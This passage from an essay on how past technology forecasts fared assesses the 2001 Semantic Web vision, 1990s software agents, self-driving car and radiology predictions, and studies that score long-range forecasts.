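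Markup has spread widely. Hogan cites a 2014 dataset with schema.org markup on more than 700,000 websites. JSON-LD, a way of writing RDF-style data in a notation web programmers already knew, was on 26.5% of websites in September 2019 and, according to W3Techs' *Usage of JSON-LD as structured data format* (2026), on 55.0% by August 2026. Open Graph, which supplies the title and picture when someone shares a link on social media, is more common still. W3Techs' *Usage statistics of structured data formats for websites* (2026) put it at 70.1% in February, when only 21.6% of websites used none of the formats W3Techs tracks. Brinkmann (2025) reported a lower figure from a different sample, an October 2024 crawl that found structured data on 16.5 million of 37.4 million websites, or 44%.

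Site-building software accounts for much of this. According to W3Techs, JSON-LD is on 97.4% of Wix sites, 85.4% of Shopify sites and 71.4% of WordPress sites. HTTP Archive's *Structured Data* notes that such systems and their plug-ins often generate the markup. Many owners therefore got JSON-LD when they chose Wix or installed a plug-in, perhaps without knowing it. If adoption means deciding to use something, probably well under 55% of owners have adopted JSON-LD.

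These percentages also don't show which facts the markup contains. Google and the schema.org community now publish monthly, in broad ranges, how many domains use each term (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). Someone could use this data to check whether terms for appointments appear on as many domains as terms for ratings.

Knowledge graphs are the other big success. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network of things and the relations between them, much like a set of triples. *Unrethinking the Semantic Web* (Hogan, Lassila and Hendler, 2026) reports that Wikidata, the open knowledge graph that supplies many of Wikipedia's fact boxes, describes more than 100 million entities and has thousands of active editors. Its query service was receiving 3.8 million queries a day in early 2018. Companies from Amazon to Zillow have their own knowledge graphs,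 and Samsung puts a personal one on every Galaxy S25 phone. These company examples don't show how widely knowledge graphs are used, though, and a private database falls far short of a web that any agent can read.

### Scoring the 2001 article

Berners-Lee and colleagues gave no date more precise than "in the near future", so their timing is hard to score. But they made at least five claims specific enough to check.

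| Claim in 2001 | Situation in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages contain meaning that software can read | More than half of websites have JSON-LD, though often only what search engines reward | Largely right |
| Publishers share vocabularies | Schema.org serves the open web, and biomedicine has hundreds of compatible ontologies | Right, but more centralised |
| Software draws conclusions from facts on many sites | This works in curated databases but is rare across the open web | Partial |
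| Agents book and negotiate for people | Language-model agents can operate ordinary websites, but people's agents seldom negotiate with each other | Partly reached by another route |
| Users can inspect the reasoning | Rule-based systems can list their steps, but language-model agents give explanations that other software can't check as proofs | Mostly failed |

"The Semantic Web" correctly predicted, with its example of the office manager, that people with no training in computer science would produce machine-readable pages using off-the-shelf software. Doing so takes even less effort than the article anticipated. The vocabularies followed the plan less closely. Anyone was supposed to be able to define new terms, with ontologies to translate between them, but the most successful vocabulary on the open web came from a few search engines.

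Poor data quality hampered automatic inference. In a crawl of 4 million RDF documents, Hogan and his co-workers found 301,000 logical inconsistencies. About 294,000 concerned data types, such as text where a number belongs. A human reader would barely notice most of these, but errors compound when software chains facts together. If each fact is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a conclusion that needs five facts has only a 77% chance of resting on correct data. Nobody can clean the whole web's data to a tolerable error rate, as a bank can with its own database.

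The 2001 vision was partly realized. The markup and the databases spread, but the system of agents meant to run on them did not.

### Forecasts with dates

Five years after the article, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall (2006), in *The Semantic Web Revisited*, were encouraged that scientists were starting to use ontologies, because the original web had also spread from a scientific community, the particle physicists at CERN. According to Hogan, they admitted that the Semantic Web was not yet present "on any scale" but argued that it soon would be, once the standards were well established.

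The precedent was a reference class of one case, chosen because it had succeeded. The prediction about scientists was right, since ontologies did become central to biomedicine, but the wider web didn't follow. The necessary standards did arrive. RDF was first standardized by 1999, the ontology language OWL in 2004, and the query language SPARQL in 2008. Standards can make markup easier, but they don't give anyone a reason to add it before others do.

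A more useful forecast came from a survey by the Pew Research Center and Elon University, which asked about a definite year. *The Fate of the Semantic Web* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports answers from 895 people, collected between December 2009 and January 2010. Of these, 47% expected that by 2020 the Semantic Web would "not be as fully effective as its creators hoped" and that average users would not have noticed much difference. Another 41% expected that it would be achieved "to a significant degree" by then and make a clear difference to average users. The remaining 12% didn't choose.

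Among the 371 longtime experts who regularly took part in these surveys, pessimists outnumbered optimists 52% to 38%. That implies the other 524 respondents split almost evenly, at about 43% each. The sample was not random, and Anderson and Rainie wanted comments more than votes, so a gap this size is weak evidence that the experts had better judgment.

The pessimists were right about effectiveness. In May 2019 Hogan sent a questionnaire to the main Semantic Web mailing list, whose members had reason to be generous. Of the 112 who rated how far practice had realised the 2001 vision, 60 chose one of the two lowest points on a five-point scale, 8 chose the fourth point and nobody chose the top. It is harder to judge whether average users had noticed a difference, since millions of people saw star ratings in search results without knowing what put them there. The investor Esther Dyson had foreseen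 this when she answered yes to the Semantic Web but added that "we won't call it that" and that no one would notice.

The comments contain better forecasts than the votes. Chris Dede, a Harvard professor, said that the Semantic Web faced the underlying problems of artificial intelligence, on which researchers had made little progress in decades, and he saw no reason to expect breakthroughs in the next decade. He was right to doubt the Semantic Web but wrong about AI, since the 2010s brought deep learning. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search company Ask.com, expected AI to accomplish many or all of the Semantic Web's goals but thought it was the wrong mechanism for doing so. Both men could reasonably have voted for the pessimistic option, although they disagreed about the most important question, which was whether AI would make major progress.

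The name "Semantic Web" fell out of use, much as "expert systems" had. The field's main conference last published a research paper with "Semantic Web" in its title in 2016, according to Hogan and colleagues. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, examined 16 illustrations of AI's history and found that none mentioned the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom, despite a surge of research between 2000 and 2010. A forecaster who used those illustrations to list past AI visions would omit the Semantic Web and would probably overestimate how often such visions succeed.

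### What the critics got right

The writer Cory Doctorow drafted the best-known attack, *Metacrap* (2001), in the same month the Scientific American article appeared. He was writing about all metadata, or data about data, that people create by hand, and he saw seven "insurmountable obstacles" to making it reliable. People lie, are lazy, make careless mistakes and describe themselves badly. No classification is neutral, every measure favours those who score well on it, and there is always more than one way to describe something.

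Some of his evidence was easy to check, such as an eBay search for "plam" that found nine misspelled listings for the Palm Pilot, a popular pocket computer, even though the misspelling meant fewer bids for the seller. To show that classifications aren't neutral, he imagined two makers of washing machines. One sells small, environmentally friendly machines and wants them classified first by energy consumption, while the other sells flashy machines and wants them classified first by colour.

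Doctorow was wrong that no amount of ease of use would overcome laziness, because Wix now writes the markup for people who do nothing. His point about lying has held up better, since rewarding sites for displaying high ratings also encourages them to invent ratings. The washing-machine problem turned out to be solvable, but more through search engines' power than through consensus, since manufacturers who want a rich snippet have to describe their products in terms the search engine accepts.

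Doctorow also proposed an alternative to asking people to describe their own pages. Google judged a page's importance by counting the links to it, which people had made for their own reasons, and he thought this kind of observation was far more reliable. Language models take this idea much further, since they learn from text that people wrote for other people.

Hogan collected ten criticisms from Doctorow and later writers, argued for and against each, and asked the mailing list's subscribers what they thought of them. The table shows how many of the 113 respondents chose one of the two points on either side of neutral when asked about the current state of the Semantic Web.

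| Criticism | Argument for | Argument against | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks usable tools | Academics built most tools to prove a concept, and many went offline | Oracle and Amazon support the standards | 83 | 15 |
| It offers too few incentives | Publishers and applications wait for each other | Search engines reward markup | 74 | 20 |
| It depends on reliable publishers | Small errors lead to nonsensical conclusions | Software can favour trustworthy sources | 62 | 26 |
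| The standards are too complex | Committees wrote them for needs that had yet to arise | The SQL database standard has 1,732 pages, and people use the parts they need | 44 | 46 |
| It requires agreement on meanings | An ontology may define mayors as people, but two American towns elected dogs | Partial agreement is still useful | 44 | 47 |
| Publishing costs too much | Converting data to RDF takes expertise | Common website software can do it automatically | 35 | 58 |
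| It solves a niche problem | Search engines already meet most needs | People may avoid harder questions because search engines can't answer them | 32 | 48 |
| Decentralisation costs too much | Querying many sites is far slower than querying one database | It protects privacy and limits monopoly | 28 | 61 |
| It won't scale | Some reasoning tasks are intractable in the worst case | Practical cases are easier, and some systems handle billions of triples | 25 | 50 |
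| Machine learning will make it redundant | Software reads ordinary text better every year | The 2001 tasks would need general AI without markup | 17 | 73 |

Hogan warned that people on this mailing list were likely to favour the Semantic Web, so their admissions are more persuasive than their denials. When 74 of 113 people who work on a technology agree that others have too little reason to adopt it, the problem is probably real. It also matches the deadlock between publishers and developers. The respondents were more confident about technical matters such as scale. Their rejection of the last criticism deserves less weight, since agreeing would have meant that their own work was about to become unnecessary.

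### The argument about machine learning

They most firmly rejected the criticism that later events have supported most. Hogan attributes it to a 2017 article by Cabeda, who argued that rapid progress in machine learning "leaves the Semantic Web in the dust". If software learned to read ordinary web pages, publishers would not need to translate them into triples.

To support this side, Hogan cited a competition in which programs build a database of facts from plain text. Its F1 score combines the share of a program's facts that are correct with the share of the available facts it finds, with 1 being perfect. On English texts, scores rose from 0.48 in 2016 to 0.58 in 2017.

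Arguing the other side, Hogan replied that 0.58 still left much to be desired, and that deep learning needed extensive training data for each task. He wrote that running Pete and Lucy's errands on the existing web, without markup, would require a general form of AI "as yet without precedent". He added that digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa already relied on Semantic Web data. Hogan was writing in the style of a debate, so these were not necessarily his own opinions.

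The reply contains a claim about what the task requires and an unstated forecast that nobody would meet that requirement soon. The claim was reasonable, because an agent that deals with any clinic's website has to handle whatever the clinic has written there, and the specialised systems of 2019 could not. The forecast proved wrong within a few years, because language models learn from general text and can do many tasks without separate training for each. Hogan and colleagues now write that today's AI is closer to Hal and C-3PO than to anything researchers had in 2001.

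The reply emphasised the level of the scores and passed over their 0.10 improvement in one year. One year of progress is weak evidence, and extrapolating from early growth had badly misled the people who forecast expert-system sales, so a careful reader in 2019 had no grounds to conclude that general language understanding was close. But "without precedent" was also poor evidence that it was far away, because every new capability lacks a precedent until someone builds it.

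In the clinic example, language models also remove the deadlock for anything a clinic already publishes in plain text. An agent that reads ordinary pages can start with all 1,000 clinics, and none of them has to spend $400. The company that trains the model pays for understanding the pages instead, and it can spread that cost over all the model's other uses.

Even so, "redundant" was too strong. The share of websites with JSON-LD more than doubled between 2019 and 2026, even as language models became widespread, because search engines continued to reward it. Markup can also give an exact price or date where a model might misread one. And however well a model reads, it can't find open appointments that a clinic keeps in a private calendar.

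### The case for reclaiming the vision

In 2026, Hendler and Lassila, who wrote the 2001 article with Berners-Lee, joined Hogan in arguing that researchers should reclaim its vision instead of rethinking it. They want to keep the goal of personal agents that people control and trust. They concede that building these agents purely from hand-written knowledge now looks too optimistic. They also think it is too optimistic to trust language models alone with important decisions, such as those about healthcare, so they favour combining the two methods.

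Hogan and colleagues argue that reaching that goal would require Pete and Lucy to have full access to their personal data and control over what their agents may do with it. The agents would have to use that data to act independently on the web and deal with other people's agents. They would also need to be reliable, share their users' aims, and be able to explain and verify their work. The researchers write that today's systems "are not really exhibiting these qualities" and that developers focus mainly on automating simple tasks.

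"Simple" is a debatable description of what agents can do by late 2026, but the complaint about dealings between agents is harder to dismiss. In the 2001 story, Lucy's agent trusts Pete's agent with her data, gets treatment details from the doctor's agent and bargains with a commercial service. An agent that fills in a clinic's booking form for Lucy is useful but does none of these things.

Hendler and Lassila are judging their own forecast. In the 2010 survey, Alex Halavais, vice president of the Association of Internet Researchers, predicted that by 2020 the Semantic Web's promoters would "change their definitions and declare victory". Hendler and Lassila have done neither. They no longer think hand-written knowledge would be enough, but they have kept the 2001 goal and admit that nobody has reached it.

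## Software agents of the 1990s, self-driving cars and AI in radiology

Companies were promising personal software agents seven years before the Semantic Web article described Pete and Lucy's. In January 1994 General Magic, a Californian company spun off from Apple, announced Telescript, a programming language for agents that would move between computers and carry out tasks. The press release, *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994), listed sorting mail and shopping among these tasks. AT&T would run the first network for the agents, PersonaLink, which would start with messaging and news and grow "rapidly" to include travel arrangements and shopping.

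A Telescript agent was a program that a user sent to do a job on another computer, such as one belonging to a shop. According to The Economist's *Have data, will travel* (1994), each agent carried a fixed budget of "teleclicks", bought by its owner, to spend on computing power and services. The article suggested that in "a decade or so" people might be as likely to meet a helpful program on their network as another person.

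Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, wanted agents to learn by watching their users. If someone always forwarded messages containing the word "meeting" to an assistant, the agent would notice and offer to do it. Her 1995 Scientific American article, *Intelligent Software*, predicted a "social revolution" in which almost anyone would have the kind of support staff then available only to a privileged few. The article gave no date for the revolution, but Maes told Wired the same year that she expected her mail agent to become a product "in the next two years", according to Elon University's database of early internet predictions.

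### What became of the 1990s agents

AT&T's PersonaLink, which performed "customized messaging tasks" for owners of two handheld devices, the Sony Magic Link and the Motorola Envoy, opened in September 1994 and closed on 30 August 1996. AT&T (1996) told customers it was closing the service because it was moving from private networks to the internet. Andy Hertzfeld of General Magic, quoted in *Sony Magic Link*, recalled that the company had hoped to sell 100,000 of the first Sony devices but sold about 15,000. The Envoy cost $1,500, and its owners could pay $400 or more a month for data over a slow wireless network, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*.

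Maes's forecast did no better. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, Nwana and Ndumu, two researchers at the British telephone company BT, judged that by 1999 nobody had shown, even in a demonstration, that an agent could be generally useful by watching its user work. They thought the field had quietly adopted the easier goal of recommending films, books and CDs from a profile of the user's tastes.

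Hyacinth Nwana had been more enthusiastic three years earlier. In *Software Agents*, Nwana (1996) warned that any information-based organisation that did not invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". He based this on the technology's wide range of uses and the number of companies investing in it. INPUT had made much the same argument about AI a decade before. The argument was weak both times, because companies can all invest for the same bad reason, especially if each treats the others' spending as evidence.

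The rest of Nwana's article was much more careful. He doubted a forecast from the research firm Ovum that sales of agent software in the United States and Europe would rise from $476 million in 1995 to at least $3.9 billion in 2000, which required growth of 52% a year. He predicted that suppliers would call ordinary products "agents", and he feared that overselling would drive away research funding. He expected simple mail filters and calendar agents soon, and agents capable of restricted buying and selling within three to five years. He thought agents that could learn, collaborate and negotiate well would take more than seven years, a forecast that no delay could prove wrong because it set no upper limit.

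A year before Ovum's deadline, Nwana and Ndumu wrote that it was still unclear who would make money from agents, or how. Most of the start-ups they named were losing money, and hardly any systems of cooperating agents were in regular use. An air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport had been dropped, partly because of politics and the difficulty of connecting it to older software. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen suggest that the companies that did invest in agents in the 1990s may have been the ones that ruined themselves.

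### Which missing parts exist in 2026

Nwana and Ndumu explained the failure with the example of a program that books a trip from a town near London to the American east coast. The program has to find airlines, hotels and railways, get times and prices from each, and fit them into one plan. Then it has to keep checking for news of a strike that might ruin the plan. They thought researchers were making good progress on planning, the part most like traditional AI, but neglecting nearly everything else.

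| Missing part | The difficulty in the 1990s | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | Programs needed agreed definitions of terms such as "first leg", and couldn't interpret a news report about a strike | Largely solved by language models |
| Access to services | Someone had to maintain directories and write translators for old reservation databases | Agents can use websites built for people, but the owners can object |
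| Trust | Users had to rely on an agent's judgment and let it hold private information | Partly solved, but text hidden in a web page can still mislead an agent |
| Payment | An agent needed money or credit, and someone had to be liable for its mistakes | Card networks have systems for agents' purchases, but liability is less settled |

Language understanding has changed the most, and it has also made access easier, since an agent can read both an airline's website and a clinic's. Nwana and Ndumu wrote that a really useful agent should be able to handle requests such as reporting on the finances of six competitors, using internet sources and spending no more than £400 on access fees. Today's agents can do the research and write the report.

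Access is also a commercial problem, however, and better language models don't solve that. The travel example assumed that airlines and hotels would gain by dealing with the customer's agent. But a shop that profits from steering customers towards certain products may prefer that they visit themselves instead of sending an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's store.

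Payment was probably not the main obstacle to software agents in the 1990s. Telescript had a security system and a budget for each agent, and AT&T could bill customers, yet its PersonaLink service lasted less than two years. This evidence is fairly weak, because expensive devices and slow modems might have made the service fail even if its agents had worked well.

Forecasts about software agents have returned along with the technology. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen record that in December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said business applications would probably "all collapse" in the era of agents. They point out that past hype does not show whether this attempt will succeed, since neural networks also went through several disappointing cycles before they succeeded.

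### Self-driving cars: five forecasts

Self-driving cars had a much better demonstration than software agents did. In October 2015, a car from Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove a blind man on public roads in Austin, Texas, with nobody else in the car. This was an early example of Level 4 automation, in which a car needs no human ready to take over as long as it stays within a certain area or set of conditions.

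The first of the five well-known forecasts below comes from a collection in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* (Greenberg and M.), and the other four come from public statements made at the time.

| Forecast | Target year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2014: a Tesla will drive from highway on-ramp to exit without the driver touching the controls | 2015 | Tesla released a version in 2018 that the driver had to supervise |
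| Ford, 2016: a high-volume Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals will be in commercial use | 2021 | Ford never released it, and its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016: most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars | 2021 | Almost none were, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
| RethinkX, a research group, 2017: self-driving electric fleets will provide 95% of American passenger miles | 2030 | Not yet due, but far off |
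| Musk, 2019: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | It had none, and its first paid rides, in 2025, had an employee in the passenger seat |

Waymo's ride business can now be compared with these forecasts. The company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator figures reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was 50% more than in September 2025. By October, its cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026).

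Waymo's robotaxi service operated in 14 cities as of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg's estimates, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to at least 3,600 cars. Musk had predicted that a single company would have nearly 300 times as many six years earlier.

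The number of cities makes the service look more widespread than it is. Bloomberg estimates that San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix have at least 2,600 of the cars between them, while Denver and San Antonio have only dozens each. Even in California, Waymo carried passengers for only about 17 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.02% of the roughly 80 billion miles that all vehicles in the state cover in a quarter. RethinkX's forecast of 95% is for the whole country and is due in four years.

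Some people foresaw the delay. In 2016, Ari Allyn-Feuer wrote that Level 4 cars would not be commercialised, or close to it, by 2021, because there were too many kinds of unusual situation. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists this among his successful forecasts. He was right about the carmakers and about the reason, but whether Level 4 cars had been commercialised by 2021 is debatable. Waymo opened a paid driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. A forecaster who had said that driverless taxi rides would be on sale by 2021 could also claim to have been right, even though almost no one in the world could use the service.

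Musk made other wrong predictions besides the two in the table. Greenberg and M. found 43 of his predictions whose deadlines had passed, of which 7 (16%) had come true on time. Of the 17 about Tesla and cars, 2 had. Musk has said that he generally aims for a date he has a 50% chance of meeting. If he had done so for these 17, and they were independent, the chance of two or fewer coming true on time would be about 1 in 850. They were not independent, since one slow technology can make several predictions fail, and journalists may remember his failures better than his successes. Still, either effect would have to be very large to explain the gap.

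### Why the demonstration was so far from the service

A self-driving taxi service has to handle situations that rarely come up in a short demonstration. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that a car can't yet handle, such as a police officer directing traffic around a fallen tree, and each occurs once in a million miles. The car would meet one every 1,000 miles on average, so a 20-mile demonstration would have a 98% chance of avoiding them all. But Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 362,000 a day, and would meet about 362 of these situations daily.

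Engineers also need to see a situation before they can be sure the car handles it. A test fleet of 50 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would take 200 days on average to encounter a particular one of the 1,000 kinds. The fastest way to find the remaining problems is to run a large fleet, but that isn't safe until most of them are fixed. Simulation helps, but only with situations that someone has thought of or recorded.

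Proving that the cars are safe takes a long time as well. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving *m* million miles without a death is e^(−0.0109*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is about 275. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's 300 million miles in October 2026 are therefore only just enough, even if none of them involved a death. Crashes without deaths are far more common, so their rate can be measured sooner, which is one reason regulators didn't wait for proof about deaths.

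People also still help the cars. Hubbard counts 161,824 times in the third quarter that Waymo's remote staff assisted a stopped car, or about 4 for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. These stops aren't necessarily dangerous, and a service can run well with them, but they mean that employees handle part of the long tail of unusual situations.

Regulation slowed some companies more than others. In California a company needs permission from one agency to operate driverless cars and from another to charge passengers. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, struck and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. The car's failure accounts for more of that delay than regulation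 does, because it happened in the kind of rare situation that made permits necessary.

Regulatory approval does not produce a service immediately. In August 2026 California approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties, and the number of census tracts in its reports rose from 1,796 to 6,298, but Waymo said it would enter the new areas gradually. Unlike a software company, which can release a program everywhere on the same day, a robotaxi company has to buy cars, find somewhere to charge and clean them, and test them on local roads. Waymo also had setbacks in areas it already served. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and its California rides fell 3% from the second quarter to the third.

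It isn't yet clear that the business is profitable. Waymo's cars drove almost 48% of their California miles that quarter without a passenger, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was preparing cars for new areas. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Other ventures in the division account for some of the loss. Riders evidently want the service, but nobody knows how quickly it would spread without a rich parent company.

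### Hinton's advice about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the best-known forecast about AI's effect on a profession. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten years, a deadline that passed in late 2026.

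He had good reason to expect rapid progress. Radiologists work with digital images, hospitals have millions of old ones with diagnoses attached, and neural networks had recently become very good at recognising objects in photographs. A year later, researchers at Stanford University announced CheXNet, a neural network that detected pneumonia in a set of chest X-rays better than four radiologists did on average. Many systems have since matched or beaten radiologists on particular tasks.

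Yet hospitals have hired more radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400, 55% more than when Hinton made his forecast. Its radiology department was also using more than 250 AI models. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, according to an article by Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. She also counted more than 700 radiology models that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale.

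Clearance shows only that a hospital may buy a product, so surveys by the European Society of Radiology are a better measure of use. In 2024, 48% of the 572 members who responded said they used AI in their practice, up from 20% in 2018. Radiologists interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so the true share may have been lower. But AI use was clearly spreading while the profession grew.

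### A trial in which AI did well

The strongest evidence that AI can improve radiologists' work comes from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women who had mammograms (X-rays to look for breast cancer). Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read the images without AI, which is normal practice in Sweden. In the other, AI estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read the images from the women at highest risk.

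Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from fewer cancers appearing later. Suppose the group without AI had 100 cancers, of which radiologists found 74 at screening and 26 appeared later. In an AI group of the same size, a 12% reduction would leave 23 appearing later. If those 23 are the 19.5% not found at screening, the group had about 118 cancers, and radiologists found 95 of them at screening. Radiologists therefore found 21 more cancers with AI, but only 3 fewer appeared before the next screening. Many of the other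 18 would presumably have come to light later, and finding them early may be a real benefit, but some might never have caused any harm.

This evidence suggests that a machine and one radiologist can do most of a job that used to take two, but it doesn't show that hospitals need only half as many radiologists. Mammograms are only one kind of image, and a study of three Vancouver hospitals in 2013 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images of any kind. They spent the rest on other work, such as performing procedures, supervising scans, teaching, and talking to other doctors. If AI reduced all their reading time by 44%, it would save about 16% of their working hours. A 19% increase in workload would bring the number of radiologists a hospital needs back to its original level, and faster, cheaper reading tends to encourage doctors to order more scans.

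A hospital that wants to replace radiologists entirely has further problems. A system may do worse on images from a different scanner or population than on its original test. A system that detects pneumonia may be unable to detect a broken rib in the same image. Someone also has to be legally responsible for the diagnosis. Some companies have gone further with easy cases. In 2022, European authorities allowed the Lithuanian company Oxipit to sell a system that reports on normal chest X-rays by itself, though radiologists still have to read the difficult images.

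Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of his forecast of what AI could do, but not of his advice to stop training radiologists. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If programmes had followed his advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have stopped around 2021, when hospitals were short of them. Anyone giving such advice needs to be confident about jobs as well as image analysis, and forecasting jobs was outside Hinton's expertise.

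### Failed, late and partial

The software agents of the 1990s failed, because they neither ran the promised errands nor attracted the expected users by the dates their promoters gave. Today's agents can do many of the same errands, so the vision may still be reached by another route, though too late for people who bought a Magic Link for its agents. Self-driving cars are late. People pay to ride in driverless taxis, but the forecasts that there would be a million robotaxis and that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars are still so far from coming true that "late" slightly understates the shortfall. AI in radiology is a partial case, because the tools spread but did not replace radiologists.

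This section includes all three cases because they are famous, largely for confident forecasts by prominent people that turned out to be wrong. So they are useful for seeing how a forecast can go wrong, but not for estimating how often that happens.

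## Studies that score old technology forecasts

To measure how often technology forecasts fail, researchers need a large set of predictions not chosen for being famous. Several groups have scored such sets, and the success rates they found for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) give the lowest figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Their project for the US Defense Department checked 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Mullins, one of the team, later scored a new set with longer horizons in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). Kott and Perconti (2018) give the highest figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, which examines predictions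 from the 1990s about warfare in 2020.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. The last study in the table covers TechCast, an online panel of experts described in *Forecasting the Technology Revolution* (Halal, 2013). The figures for Fye and colleagues and for TechCast are as Kott and Perconti report them.

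| Study | Forecasts scored | Horizon | Rule for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Mostly 20 years or less | The event happens within 30% of the horizon, on either side of the predicted year | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, including 128 about technology | 10 years or more | The same, or within the forecaster's own range of dates | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
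| Albright | 100 | 33 years | Eight judges rate it, on average, as a good prediction that came true by 2000 | About 45% overall, about 80% in computing and communication |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | A working system exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% overall, 87% for information technologies, 65% for physical ones |
| Halal | Repeated checks of TechCast's forecasts | 10 years | Compares the predicted and actual years of reaching 30% adoption in industrialised countries | Average error of +3/−1 years |

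### A window that widens with the horizon

Mullins explains the 30% rule with a forecast made in 1990 about the year 2000. The horizon is ten years, so the forecast succeeds if the event happens within three years of 2000. It fails if the event happens in 1996 or 2004. Counting an early event as a failure makes sense if the forecast is for planning a factory, but less sense if someone only wanted to know whether the technology would exist by 2000.

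A forecast made in 1990 about 2020 counts as a success if the event happens within nine years of 2020. Being four years late is therefore a failure for a ten-year forecast but a success for a thirty-year one. Mullins found success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that. These rates don't show that thirty-year forecasts are as precise as ten-year ones, because the rule allows them three times as much error.

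Kott and Perconti's rule sets a deadline, while the 30% rule sets a window. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain guided shell in 2020. If a manufacturer put the shell on sale in 2008, the forecast would be a success under Kott and Perconti's rule but a failure under the 30% rule, whose window runs from mid-2012 to mid-2027. If the shell arrived in 2025, the results would be reversed. A deadline favors forecasts of things that were already close, so this difference probably explains some of the gap between 14% and 76%.

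### Which forecasts get into the sample

Mullins and the earlier study used nearly the same rule, so the rule can't explain the gap between their results, but their samples differed. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that paid for Mullins's study, chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour. Success rates still varied widely among them. In a NASA report from the 1970s, 19 of 28 forecasts were right (68%), compared with 11 of 61 (18%) in a 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. A sample drawn mostly from documents like RAND's would have produced a figure much closer to 14%.

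The same problem affects comparisons between methods. In Mullins's data, forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those based on expert opinion only 16%, but nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND study. Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were more accurate. They found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when, so a scoring rule based on dates will favour quantitative methods.

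Mullins compared these rates with the success rate of a random guess, which she put at 21%. She spread predicted dates evenly over 36 years and events evenly over 59 years, which assumes that every predicted event happens within 59 years. Many never happen, so the true rate for guessing may be lower. She also concluded that all seven methods she tested beat guessing, but two of them scored below 21%, and her test had only failed to prove that those two were worse than guessing.

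The studies agree that forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication as correct, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, and Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about information technologies scored 22 percentage points higher than those about physical technologies. Albright's explanation is that computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to follow. These findings are encouraging for forecasts of what software will be able to do, but few of the forecasts studied were about how many people would use a technology.

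### Vague forecasts and the people who judge them

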